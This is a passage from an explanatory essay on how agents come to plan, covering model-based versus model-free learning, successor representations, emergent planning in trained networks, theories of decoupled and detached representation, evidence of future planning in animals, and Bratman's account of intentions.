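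Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Overall, a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The effect of winning was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, the dependence on transition was reliably positive in 10, and 7 people showed both. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for cached values and 39% for the model. They also scanned the players' brains and found that signals in the ventral striatum, a region that many researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, reflected both strategies. The signals reflected the model more strongly in people whose choices relied on it more.

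The two-stage task does not always distinguish model-based agents from model-free ones. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can pass as model-based under some conditions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that small changes to the design can make purely model-free agents produce the pattern that researchers treat as evidence of a model. For example, a player who remembers the last trial could learn from reward alone to choose the right-hand option after a win on blue, a more elaborate habit that would look like foresight.

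### Storing where things lead

Some agents store neither a value for each action nor a full model. In a *successor representation*, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit each state in future if it goes on behaving as it does now. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan and gives this definition:

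M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ gives later visits less weight. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of discounted visits to s′ for an agent that starts in *s*. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies these numbers by the rewards and adds them up:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

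The agent can learn M in much the same way as cached values. After a step from *s* to s′, it moves M's row for *s* towards one visit to *s* plus γ times the row for s′. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can therefore learn M in a model-free way and still respond quickly when rewards change, much as a model-based agent does.

It responds more slowly when routes change than when rewards change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests these changes separately. People first watch two sequences of three pictures, A → C → E, which earns a reward of 10, and B → D → F, which earns 1. They then see only the last two pictures of each sequence, after either the rewards or the endings have been swapped. If the rewards are swapped, C → E is worth 1 and D → F is worth 10. If the endings are swapped,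 C leads to F and D leads to E, while E and F keep their rewards. Finally, people choose between A and B. B is now the better choice in both cases, but they have not seen A or B since the change.

Ignoring discounting, the agent's row for A contains one visit each to A, C and E. If the rewards swap, the agent looks up the new reward for E and correctly values A at 1. If the endings swap, it updates its row for C, but its row for A still lists E, so it values A at 10 although A now leads to a reward of 1. An agent with a world model stores each step separately, so it combines the old step from A to C with the new step from C to F and correctly values A at 1.

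| What the agent stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the endings swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cached values | A | A |
| Successor representation | B | A |
| World model | B | B |

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. People relying only on cached values should fail to adapt to either change, while people with a perfect world model should adapt to both. The result is consistent with people using a successor representation, at least in part.

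Another possible explanation is that people have a full world model but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Showing people the new endings many more times could distinguish the two explanations. A slow learner with a world model would eventually stop choosing A, whereas a simple successor learner would keep choosing A until it saw A again.

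The successor representation also weakens the older evidence for world models from latent learning and devaluation. A rat exploring an empty maze can build up M without any reward, and when it finds food it only has to fill in one entry of R. A rat whose row of M for the lever includes the pellet will stop pressing once the pellet is worth nothing. So neither finding shows that an animal represents the separate steps between an action and its result.

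A successor representation, M, contains information about single steps, even though the agent using it seems to lack that information. *Reward Bases* writes M as the sum I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I is the identity matrix and T holds the probability of each single step under the agent's present policy. This sum equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so T can be calculated from an accurate M. The agent never makes this calculation when it chooses an action. Even if it did, T would describe only the steps the agent takes under its present policy, so the agent still couldn't tell where an action it never takes would lead.

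### Plans in networks without an explicit model

In artificial agents, "model-free" usually means that engineers built and trained the system without a separate part that predicts the next state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that in model-based systems, we know where the model is because the designers put it there. A network trained without such a part might still develop something similar by itself.

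Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network carries an internal state from one move to the next and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

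To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers called *probes* to read information from the network's internal state. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the plan they could read from its internal state improved during the wait.

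The probes show that the network stores a plan, but not whether it uses the plan, as with the lamp's colour in the corridor. To test this, Bush and colleagues altered the network's internal state. In levels with a short route and a long route, they added activity representing "never step here" along the short route and activity representing the first step onto the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random activity of similar strength. Similar changes to the planned path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random activity.

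The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples in which the agent seems to drop a bad route for a better one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) helps fill this gap by describing the mechanism in a network of the same design. That network has 59 *path channels*, which are grids of activity that mark where a box or the player will move in a given direction. Removing the information these channels carried over from earlier moves lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

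Taufeeque and colleagues also found that some of the network's connections extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps, so that another path can take its place. The researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths and got the network to solve a forty-by-forty level, although it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards.

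Other networks show similar signs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the part of the chess program Leela that proposes moves represents future moves even with the program's search switched off, and that these representations affect its choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced this up to seven moves ahead, though it varied a lot between positions. In *HRM-Agent* (2025), a maze-running network settled on its next decision faster when it kept its internal state from the previous step. This is only indirect evidence that the state contained the path to the goal, since other useful information in it could have the same effect.

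Looking up a value is still different from working out consequences, but given these results, we can no longer tell from the label "model-free" which of the two a trained agent does. The Sokoban network learned as a Skinnerian agent, because only reward shaped its connections, but it plays largely as a Popperian one, because it discards bad routes before moving. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher and Fellows, 2026) proves that agents that learn values for a rich enough set of goals implicitly encode an accurate world model in those values. As with the successor matrix, an agent may encode this model without using it.

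### How does one kind of creature become the next?

Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, objects that Dennett leaves the steps of his tower largely unexplained. In his account of how Skinnerian creatures arose, neurons compete to form lasting connections, reward preserves the useful ones, and animals that find the wrong things rewarding die out. She finds no comparable account of how creatures with inner models evolved from Skinnerian creatures.

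She also asks what selects among the outputs of an inner model. The outside world cannot, because the creature has not acted yet. An inner judge who understands the options cannot either, because Dennett holds that creatures can use such models without comprehending them. The step to Gregorian creatures has a circularity problem, because a word can draw attention to a relation only if the creature can already track it. Some of the abilities that words are supposed to explain may therefore have had to exist before words.

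In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admits that he said too little about the transitions between his four kinds of creature, which he calls cartoons of real minds. He then sketches a path from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. He suggests that in the simplest Popperian creatures, each available option arouses an immediate good or bad feeling, and the creature ranks the options by these feelings. His example is the *Garcia effect*, in which a rat learns from a single illness to avoid food with a particular smell. He grants that such a rat is easy to fool and has only a crude substitute for a model. He also thinks that cooperation and shared attention could have evolved alongside language, and that people came to understand words by using them.

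Dennett's sketch gives a plausible account of what does the choosing, since feelings can rank options without an inner judge, but it only partly explains how a rat could stop pressing the lever. The Garcia effect explains how a rat could come to loathe a pellet after one illness. The rats that avoided the food magazine had apparently learned this aversion, yet they still pressed the lever. To stop, they would also have needed to use a link from the lever to the pellet, and the sketch does not explain where that link comes from.

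The Sokoban network shows that training on reward alone can produce links of this kind, along with a way of choosing among options without a separate part to evaluate them. But it is not a model of evolution, because its designers gave it a grid-shaped internal state that suits the puzzle, and the agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained on 250 million moves.

Reward also doesn't always favour inner testing. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies agents that can spend a step thinking, which earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. It proves that whether such an agent learns to think depends on the policy it starts with. If thinking does not yet lead to better actions, reward does not reinforce it. This is close to Clatterbuck's chicken-and-egg problem, but one level lower in the tower.

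## When does a representation come free of the present stimulus and of a single response?

A Popperian creature, which tests actions in its head before trying them, has to represent things that are not in front of it and use the same knowledge in different ways as it compares options. These abilities often go together, but an agent can have either without the other.

Suppose a hungry monkey sees a fruit tree and climbs it to eat. On a hot afternoon, it sees the same tree and sits in its shade. Its representation of the tree can guide different responses, but it has this representation only while it is looking at the tree. By contrast, a robot vacuum cleaner can store the position of its charging dock and drive there from three rooms away when its battery runs low. It can use the stored position without seeing the dock, but only to drive home.

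| | Needs a present or recent stimulus | Needs no such stimulus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serves one response | A cockroach feels a gust of air and runs | A vacuum cleaner with a low battery drives to a dock it cannot see |
| Serves many responses | A monkey that sees a fruit tree climbs it or rests in its shade | A hiker at home remembers a fruit tree, and can plan to eat from it, shelter under it or tell a friend about it |

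The philosopher Kim Sterelny's theory of how beliefs evolved is about the step from the top row to the bottom row. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of how animals came to think about absent things is about the step from the left column to the right.

### From detecting to believing

Sterelny's theory in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) starts with the *detection system*, which links one cue in the environment to one response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, gives Sterelny's example of a cockroach, whose hair cells register the gust of air from a striking toad and set it running. Such a system takes few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit it. Male fireflies find mates by approaching the flashes typical of their species, and some predators produce the same flashes to lure and eat them.

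How well a detection system works depends on the environment. Sterelny calls an environment *transparent* if simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal. It is *translucent* if the things that matter correspond to cues in complicated ways, so that one cue can have several causes. It is *hostile* if other organisms create this ambiguity, for example through camouflage or mimicry.

An animal can cope with unreliable cues by combining several, which Sterelny calls *robust tracking*. Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler deciding whether to reject an egg uses the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Suppose one egg in ten is a cuckoo's, and each of three independent cues is three times as likely with a cuckoo's egg as with the warbler's own. The odds that an egg is a cuckoo's start at 1 to 9. One cue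 raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and all three raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

A warbler that tracks eggs robustly may still respond to them in only one way. Sterelny's other improvement is *response breadth*, the ability to respond to the same thing in more than one way. An animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on as before while keeping watch. When an animal combines robust tracking with response breadth, it has what Sterelny calls *decoupled representations*. These track some aspect of the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. He considers them belief-like, because a belief that a predator is nearby does not determine what to do about it.

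He claims that misleading cues can lead an animal to evolve something like beliefs, but do not guarantee it. Selection favours the more elaborate system only if the benefits of better control outweigh its disadvantages and suitable variation is available.

### When are errors cheap?

Sterelny adds that selection can favour a less accurate mechanism over a more accurate one, as long as its errors are cheap and it drives only one type of behaviour. Take two mechanisms for detecting predators. A jumpy one misses 1% of predators and gives a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when there is none. A calm one misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm on only 2% of safe occasions. If a miss costs 100 units of fitness and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost per occasion is

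100 × P(predator) × miss rate + 1 × P(no predator) × false-alarm rate

If a predator is present on one occasion in ten, the expected loss is 0.28 for the jumpy mechanism and about 1.02 for the calm one. Selection then favours the jumpy mechanism, even though it is wrong about 18% of the time and the calm one only about 3%. If a predator is present on one occasion in a thousand, the expected loss is about 0.20 for the jumpy mechanism and about 0.03 for the calm one, so selection favours the calm one. The loss from each kind of error is the same in both environments, so to predict which mechanism selection will favour, we also need to know how common predators are.

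This exposes a gap in Sterelny's claim but doesn't refute it. He says only that selection *can* favour the less accurate mechanism, and he could count how often an error occurs as part of the harm it does.

He expects accuracy to matter more once a state guides many behaviours. A bias towards seeing predators may suit an animal that uses the state only to flee, but if the animal also uses the state to choose where to feed and nest, the same bias would keep it away from good feeding places and safe nests. This is plausible, but accuracy helps only to the extent that behaviour depends on the state. An animal that did much the same whether or not it registered a predator would gain little from registering predators correctly.

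### Is a wide range of responses enough?

One objection is that an animal with a range of responses to the same thing may only be perceiving it more finely. When a vervet monkey recognises a martial eagle, it may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out that the monkey may be registering three different things (an eagle far away, an eagle in the middle distance and an eagle about to strike) and have a single fixed response to each. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response, and Papineau accepts this as fair.

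Papineau proposes instead that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states, such as hunger or the need to cool down. The monkey's representation of the fruit tree meets this definition. The frog's visual representations probably do not, because the frog uses different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats. Damage to its visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

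His definition also separates the habitual lever-pressing described in the previous section from pressing that depends on a link between the lever and the food. A rat that has learned such a link, through what Papineau calls *response-outcome* conditioning, could respond to a bell by pressing a lever when hungry and pulling a chain when thirsty. Its representation of the bell would then be decoupled in Papineau's sense.

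The motivational definition would make decoupled representations much more common than Sterelny suspects. He conjectures that they may not have appeared until great apes began to keep track of what others think. But Papineau notes that Sterelny himself assumes that rats are capable of response-outcome learning when he explains some experiments on them, so by this definition rats have decoupled representations.

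Papineau's motivational definition counts the different ends for which an animal can use a representation. Sterelny, whose definition counts the different means an animal can use, could reply that Papineau's leaves out something important. Whether a vervet monkey hides, fights or watches, its aim is to avoid being eaten. If it used its representation of the eagle only for that aim, the representation would not be decoupled on Papineau's definition, however cleverly the monkey chose among its defences. Human beliefs are flexible in both their ends and their means, so comparing animals with people does not show which kind of flexibility is essential.

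*Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, argues that response breadth and decoupling can each occur without the other. An animal might choose among many responses on the basis of immediate stimuli, each specific to one function. Another might use long-term memory and general-purpose knowledge to decide between only two options. On this view, response breadth and decoupling tend to evolve together because decoupled representations help an animal with many options choose well. Sterelny, by contrast, treats decoupled representation as just a very broad form of response breadth.

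In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2009) argues that decoupling, as Sterelny defines it, fails to capture what is belief-like about a representation, and that decoupling, properly understood, is found throughout multicellular animals. If so, it cannot mark a late step on the way to human thought. In a thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this argument and against the opposite complaint that detection systems are too simple to explain much of even the most basic behaviour.

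One could defend Sterelny's scheme by treating its systems as idealised types. Spurrett treats detection systems this way, and finds the type useful even if no animal has a pure example. Real animals would then differ in how far they depart from the simplest type. The scheme could still be used to describe animals, but merely having decoupled representations would no longer set an animal apart.

Papineau suggests looking for a different dividing line, in how animals store causal knowledge. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press it. But they do learn to press if a brief flash precedes each delivery that comes without a press, as if they had worked out that either the lever or the flash could bring food. Papineau still thinks the rat's knowledge is probably just a tendency to press the lever when hungry, in which case the rat can't use it for anything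 else. An agent that stored "pressing brings food" as a separate representation could combine it with other knowledge, for instance to stop a rival from reaching the lever.

### Do desires need the same explanation?

Sterelny does not think his account of belief extends to desire. All the parts of an animal's body benefit from its reproduction, so none gains by sending the others false signals. Signals such as thirst should therefore become clear and reliable over time. A fixed ranking of drives can then determine what the animal does first, and it is hard to see what it would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of just feeling thirsty. Sterelny reserves "preference" for motivation that represents goals in the outside world and allows an agent to work out how to reach them. He attributes preferences to humans and their close extinct relatives, and perhaps to a few other species.

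Spurrett argues that the inside of the body can be translucent without being hostile. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. Several types of receptor, spread unevenly over the skin, provide information about temperature. The ratio of cold to warm receptors is about 8 to 1 on the human nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks and chin, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals to assess temperature, much as the warbler combines cues about an egg.

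Even perfectly clear signals would not settle what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Each option has its own drawbacks and risks, and being eaten once is far worse than often being a little hungry. Spurrett concludes that an animal with many possible responses can benefit from a general sensitivity to reward, which lets it compare how rewarding different actions are.

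Sterelny could accept all of this and still deny that such an animal has preferences, because an agent with a cached value for each action can compare returns without representing any goal. Spurrett anticipates this reply and says Sterelny has chosen the wrong target. He thinks the core of the everyday idea of desire is motivational strength: when an agent can do only one of two things, it does the one it wants more. Whether desire evolved in the way belief did therefore depends partly on what we call a desire. Whether the body is transparent to itself is a factual question, though, and Spurrett's examples against it are hard to answer.

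An animal's thirst reflects only its present need for water. A person who packs water before a walk acts on a need she does not yet have, and even a clearer sense of her present thirst would not explain this.

### Thinking about what is absent

Gärdenfors's theory deals with this other kind of independence. His *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995) begins with an animal that may have no representation of its prey. A snake strikes a mouse by sight or by sensing its heat, follows it by smell after it runs off, and finds its head by touch to swallow it. If the mouse dies in full view, the snake still follows the scent trail. The snake uses these senses one at a time and does not combine what they detect. A cat, by contrast, combines information from its eyes, ears, nose and paws. When a mouse disappears behind one side of a curtain, the cat expects it to come out at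 the other.

A *cued* representation stands for something that is present, or is at least triggered by something in a recent situation. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse there has a cued representation, and so does an animal that responds to a signal after a short delay. A *detached* representation stands for something that is not present, and nothing in a recent situation has triggered it. Gärdenfors gives the example of a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill with no stick in view, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves, and returns to fish for termites with it.

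He admits that detachment comes in degrees. The word "recent" causes particular difficulty. In a short corridor, the corridor robot's stored "left" counts as cued because the robot saw the lamp a moment ago. In a long enough corridor, the sighting would no longer be recent, and the same memory state would apparently become detached, though nothing about the robot had changed.

Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, avoid this problem by calling a representation detached if the agent can produce it without sensory input that evokes it. By this definition, the robot's "left" is cued however long the corridor is, because only a lamp can make the robot write it. The vacuum cleaner's representation of its dock is detached, because the vacuum cleaner can call up the dock's position from anywhere in the house.

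Brinck and Gärdenfors also divide detached representations into *referent-dependent* ones, which rely on something that exists outside the agent, such as the places on a rat's mental map, and *referent-independent* ones, which do not, such as a person's idea of a unicorn. They put the chimpanzee's stick in the second group because the animal represents a tool it has yet to make. But they also say the distinction depends on whether an agent could have the representation without ever having encountered what it is about. A chimpanzee that has used sticks before has already encountered them, so the unicorn is the clearer example.

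In the 1995 paper, Gärdenfors adopts Dennett's term *inner environment* for the collection of an animal's detached representations. To test for a spatial inner environment, he suggests removing an obstacle from a familiar route and seeing whether the animal takes the new shortcut.

### Planning for present and future needs

An animal can represent an absent object while still caring only about a present need. The chimpanzee at the termite hill, for example, wants termites now. Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, classifies planners by this difference between representing an absent object and representing a need that is not present.

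She counts an agent as planning only if it constructs and tests a set of instructions for getting from its starting point to a goal before it acts on them. Running through a learned routine does not count, nor does choosing between branches that were already part of an inherited programme. Acting towards a represented goal is not enough either. Someone reaching for a fruit may compare the position of their hand with the position they are aiming for, but they do this while their arm is moving, whereas a planner compares possible actions before it moves.

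Because animals cannot describe their plans, Gulz looks for flexible and novel behaviour, though she treats these as signs rather than proof. In one study, an experimenter carried a chimpanzee around a field while someone hid up to 18 pieces of food. When released, the chimpanzee found nearly all of them. Its route had no detectable relation to the experimenter's and was not much longer than the one it might have taken with all the food in view. Since the chimpanzee had never travelled that route, it could not have been repeating a learned sequence of movements.

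Gulz calls an agent that plans only for needs it has now an *immediate planner*. An *anticipatory planner* can also plan for needs it expects to have later. She illustrates the difference with two friends on the last day of a holiday. Neither is tired. One wants to take a bus to another village and eat lobster, but the other stays behind because she expects to be tired on the long journey home the next day.

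A plan can be for a future need even if the agent acts on it immediately. Someone who gathers firewood on a warm afternoon, for example, is planning for the cold that night. But an animal can store food for the winter without a plan. Gulz gives the example of squirrels gathering nuts, which she calls anticipatory behaviour without anticipatory planning because all squirrels do it in much the same way, whatever their circumstances. Gärdenfors adds that if someone fills a squirrel's stores, it keeps gathering until the urge passes.

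To test whether an agent such as the squirrel is planning ahead, we can check whether it changes its preparations when it learns something new about its future needs. An anticipatory planner should, because it knows why it is preparing. If the woman gathering firewood hears that she will be sleeping in a heated house, she can stop, whereas an agent with only a built-in urge to gather wood would continue.

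Gulz thinks the two planners differ in kind rather than degree, because an immediate planner would need new components before it could plan for future needs, however good it became at planning for present ones. She imagines two versions of an animal that seeks shelter. One seeks it only when it is cold, while the other may seek it while it is still warm. Gärdenfors explains that the first version lacks a detached representation of its own need, which an animal must have to plan for the future. A cued representation is enough to plan for the present.

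### Where does the agent place itself?

Brinck and Gärdenfors fit these ideas into three levels of intentional agent. An intentional agent, in their sense, is one whose behaviour we can explain by its beliefs and desires. Unlike Dennett in his account of the intentional stance, they treat intentionality as a property of the agent itself.

At the lowest level, an agent has representations. A bird that sees an object as food adds something to the information from its eyes, and it can be wrong about the object. At the middle level, an agent's detached representations form a coherent model of the outside world, which Brinck and Gärdenfors call an *inner world*. The agent can use this model to work out what different actions would lead to.

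To act on its inner world, an agent must be aware of its own place in the present situation. Brinck and Gärdenfors call this *indexical self-awareness*. A rat with a perfect map of a maze, for example, cannot plan a route unless the map shows where the rat is now. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of a dental appointment. To keep it, Liz Taylor must know that Liz Taylor should be at the dentist's at noon on the first of April, that she herself is Liz Taylor, and that today is the first of April.

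An agent should therefore keep some of its representations tied to the present. The vacuum cleaner can represent a distant dock without seeing it, but it needs up-to-date information about its own position to get there.

At the highest level, an agent also has *detached self-awareness*, meaning it can represent itself apart from its present situation. For instance, a woman who expects to lose her job can consider how she would cope. Small children seem to find something similar difficult. In an experiment by Piaget and Inhelder, a child faces three model mountains and draws what a doll on the other side would see. Younger children draw their own view, though Brinck and Gärdenfors note that later research found that children can take the doll's view much earlier than Piaget supposed.

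Planning for future needs belongs at this level because an agent must represent desires it does not have yet. It must also hold back its present desires while it plans, as Gulz's traveller did when she turned down the lobster although she was not yet tired.

The three levels mainly track whether a representation is independent of the present stimulus, not how many uses the agent has for it. A robot could model a whole building in detail, predict the results of its movements and track its own position, yet use all this only to return to its dock. It would have much of what the middle level requires but lack the flexibility that Sterelny associates with belief.

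### Choosing a tool before it is needed

In the 1990s, Gulz, Brinck and Gärdenfors all saw no convincing evidence that any animal except humans plans for future needs. Mulcahy and Call's 2006 study of bonobos and orangutans later became a well-known challenge to this view. Lind (2018) describes its design in *What can associative learning do for planning?*

Each ape first learned two ways to get a reward from an apparatus: pushing a tube into it and using a hook to reach a bottle. The ape then entered the test room and found useful tools alongside three kinds of useless object. The apparatus was out of reach behind a barrier and was not always visible. After the ape made a choice, the experimenters led it to a waiting room and removed everything it had left behind. When the ape returned after a delay, it had access to the apparatus, but it could get the reward only if it had taken a useful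 tool with it. The four tests differed in the tool the ape needed and the length of the delay.

The experimenters cleared away the other objects, so the ape's earlier choice determined whether it could succeed. The delay separated the choice of a tool from its use, but nothing in the design made the reward less attractive when the ape chose than when it returned. An ape that wanted the reward the whole time could therefore succeed by planning for a current need, as an immediate planner in Gulz's sense does.

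*Mental time travel in animals* (Latham, Miller and Pedersen, 2024) describes an experiment by Boeckle and colleagues that gave New Caledonian crows a harder choice. There were three types of apparatus, and each needed a different tool. A crow saw one apparatus with meat in it and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it chose among three tools and a piece of apple, which it liked less than meat. Ten minutes after that, it could carry its tool to the apparatus. A crow that chose at random would pick the right object one time in four. All the crows that had passed the training succeeded.

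The crow must choose a tool for an apparatus it can no longer see. But it saw the apparatus five minutes earlier, so its representation may still count as cued under Gärdenfors's 1995 definition. It also presumably wants the meat throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence that crows can match a tool to a task that is out of sight than that they can foresee a need.

Latham and colleagues also discuss scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. If a dominant bird has watched a jay hide its food, the jay tends to move the food, but only if the jay has stolen from another bird's store. The jays also seem to remember what they hid, where and when. Latham and colleagues report similar behaviour in several other species, including ravens.

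Latham and colleagues distinguish four ways to represent when something happens. An animal can represent how long ago an event happened or how long until it will happen, its order relative to other events, its position on a timeline, or simply that it is past or future. A jay that needs to know whether hidden food is still edible benefits most from representing how long ago it hid the food, while a crow choosing a tool may need only to represent the task as future. Latham and colleagues argue that any of the four can be enough for *mental time travel*, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, if the animal has the other abilities it requires. On this liberal view, the crow could be a mental time traveller and still be an immediate planner, because it can represent a future task without representing a future need.

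### Could the tool itself be the reward?

The apes may not have needed to represent the future, because associative learning reproduced much of the result in Lind's simulations. Papineau describes a process, *secondary reinforcement*, that could explain this. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on the way to food, it comes to value the landmark itself. In the same way, an ape that has often used a hook to get a reward may come to value hooks.

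The cached-value rule from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose each training trial has two steps, picking up the hook and then using it for a reward worth 1. Both values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and there is no discounting. On the first trial, only the value of using the hook rises, to 0.2. On the second trial, the value of picking it up also starts to rise, because this now leads to a step with some value:

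value of picking up the hook = 0 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.04

After five trials the hook's value is about 0.26, and after twenty it is about 0.93. The useless objects have never led to a reward, so their value is still 0. When the ape later chooses an object, it takes the hook because the hook has the highest value. When it returns and sees the apparatus, it does what it learned to do in training. Each step depends on something the ape can see at the time, so it never needs a detached representation of the apparatus or of the reward.

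This explanation fits the crows less easily. According to Latham and colleagues, training always used one apparatus and the test used a different one. A crow that had only learned to value one tool would have chosen wrongly when the apparatus changed. An associative learner could still succeed if it remembered which apparatus it had just seen and had learned which tool worked with each. It would need memory and more elaborate associations, but not a representation of a future need.

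Another kind of evidence is whether an animal prepares only when preparation is useful. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) describes an orangutan that began hanging up the tool he used to rake in rewards. He did this mostly when he could anticipate needing the tool again, and rarely when he could not. If he had looked after the tool only because he valued it, he should have done so in both situations. The tool's unusual size or weight may also have prompted him to hang it up. The study covers only one animal, and an associative learner could produce the same pattern if it had learned that some situations lead to more rewards than others.

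Evidence from less controlled settings has similar limits. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (2026) reports that some bonobos in a semi-natural captive group arrived at an experimental device already carrying tools, or materials they could make into tools. The paper interprets this as evidence that the bonobos predicted a need and represented a suitable tool for it. They brought the tools without an experimenter forcing them to choose. But a bonobo that had come to value such objects might also carry them, so it would help to know how often the animals carried them when not going to the device.

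*Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (2013) found that the long calls of wild males indicate where they will travel over about the next day, and that other orangutans adjust their own movements accordingly. This is much longer than the crows' fifteen minutes. The study presents the result as strong evidence of planning, but says that the calls indicate travel direction "regardless of the mechanisms used". A male might have a detached representation of a distant tree, or he might have a lasting tendency to travel in one direction, which also affects how he calls.

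Gulz's test, which changes what the animal knows about its future, can help separate these explanations. Suppose an ape has learned to use the hook, and an experimenter offers it a choice between the hook and a small treat. The hook is more attractive than the treat as long as the ape expects to use it. The experimenter can vary whether the apparatus will be there later and whether the ape is hungry now.

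| Situation at the time of choice | Agent with only cached values | Immediate planner | Anticipatory planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry, and the apparatus will be there later | Hook | Hook | Hook |
| Hungry, but has just seen someone take the apparatus away for good | Hook | Treat | Treat |
| Not hungry, but will be when the apparatus is available | Hook | Treat | Hook |

In the last row, the treat should be something the ape enjoys without being hungry, such as a toy. The second situation distinguishes agents with cached values from planners, and the third distinguishes the two kinds of planner. Both situations are needed, because an agent with only cached values makes the same choice as an anticipatory planner in the third.

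The ape's first choice after each change matters most, because over repeated trials an associative learner could learn a separate value for the hook in each situation. But the third situation also requires the ape to know that it will be hungry later, and it may need to experience the feeding schedule to know this. The experimenter would have to let it learn the schedule without the hook, and then see what it does the first time the hook is available under that schedule.

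## What does a stored intention add to stored beliefs and desires?

An anticipatory planner may foresee on Monday that she will be lonely on Friday without deciding what to do about it. If she decides on Monday to visit her sister, she also stores an *intention*, a commitment to a course of action that limits what she deliberates about later. It is not obvious why she needs one, because she will go anyway if a visit is what she most wants on Friday, and if it isn't, Monday's decision seems to get in her way.

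The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions have a role that beliefs and desires cannot fill. One of his arguments comes from an earlier philosopher, Paul Grice.

### Building creatures one capacity at a time

Grice described his method, *creature construction*, in his 1974 paper "Method in Philosophical Psychology". He imagined a series of creatures instead of studying how people use words such as "believe" and "want". He described a creature and its living conditions, asked what capacity it would need to cope with them, and gave that capacity to the next creature. His simplest creatures absorb energy without moving. Later ones have to change posture, and others have to search, because energy is not always plentiful. At each stage the theorist compares the imaginary creature with real ones and revises the design if it does not match. The series shows what a capacity is for, but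 not when or how it evolved.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman credits this strategy to Grice and cites his own essay "Valuing and the Will", which applies it to planning. Bratman's series starts with a creature that has beliefs and desires and always acts on its strongest desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives a similar principle as an example of everyday psychology: if someone has two desires and acts on one of them, she will, other things being equal, act on the stronger.

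Such a creature might go into a bar on its way to the station on Friday, though a moment's thought would have weakened the urge. The next creature can reflect on its desires and act on those that remain, so it walks past the bar. But it still decides each question only when the question comes up. By Friday the trains may be full, and the sister may have gone out because she could not count on a visitor.

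The next creature can decide on Monday what it will do on Friday. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) explains that Bratman uses "plan" and "intention" for the same thing, a stable controller of conduct. An agent who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to reconsider it, and unless she reconsiders, we can expect her to carry it out.

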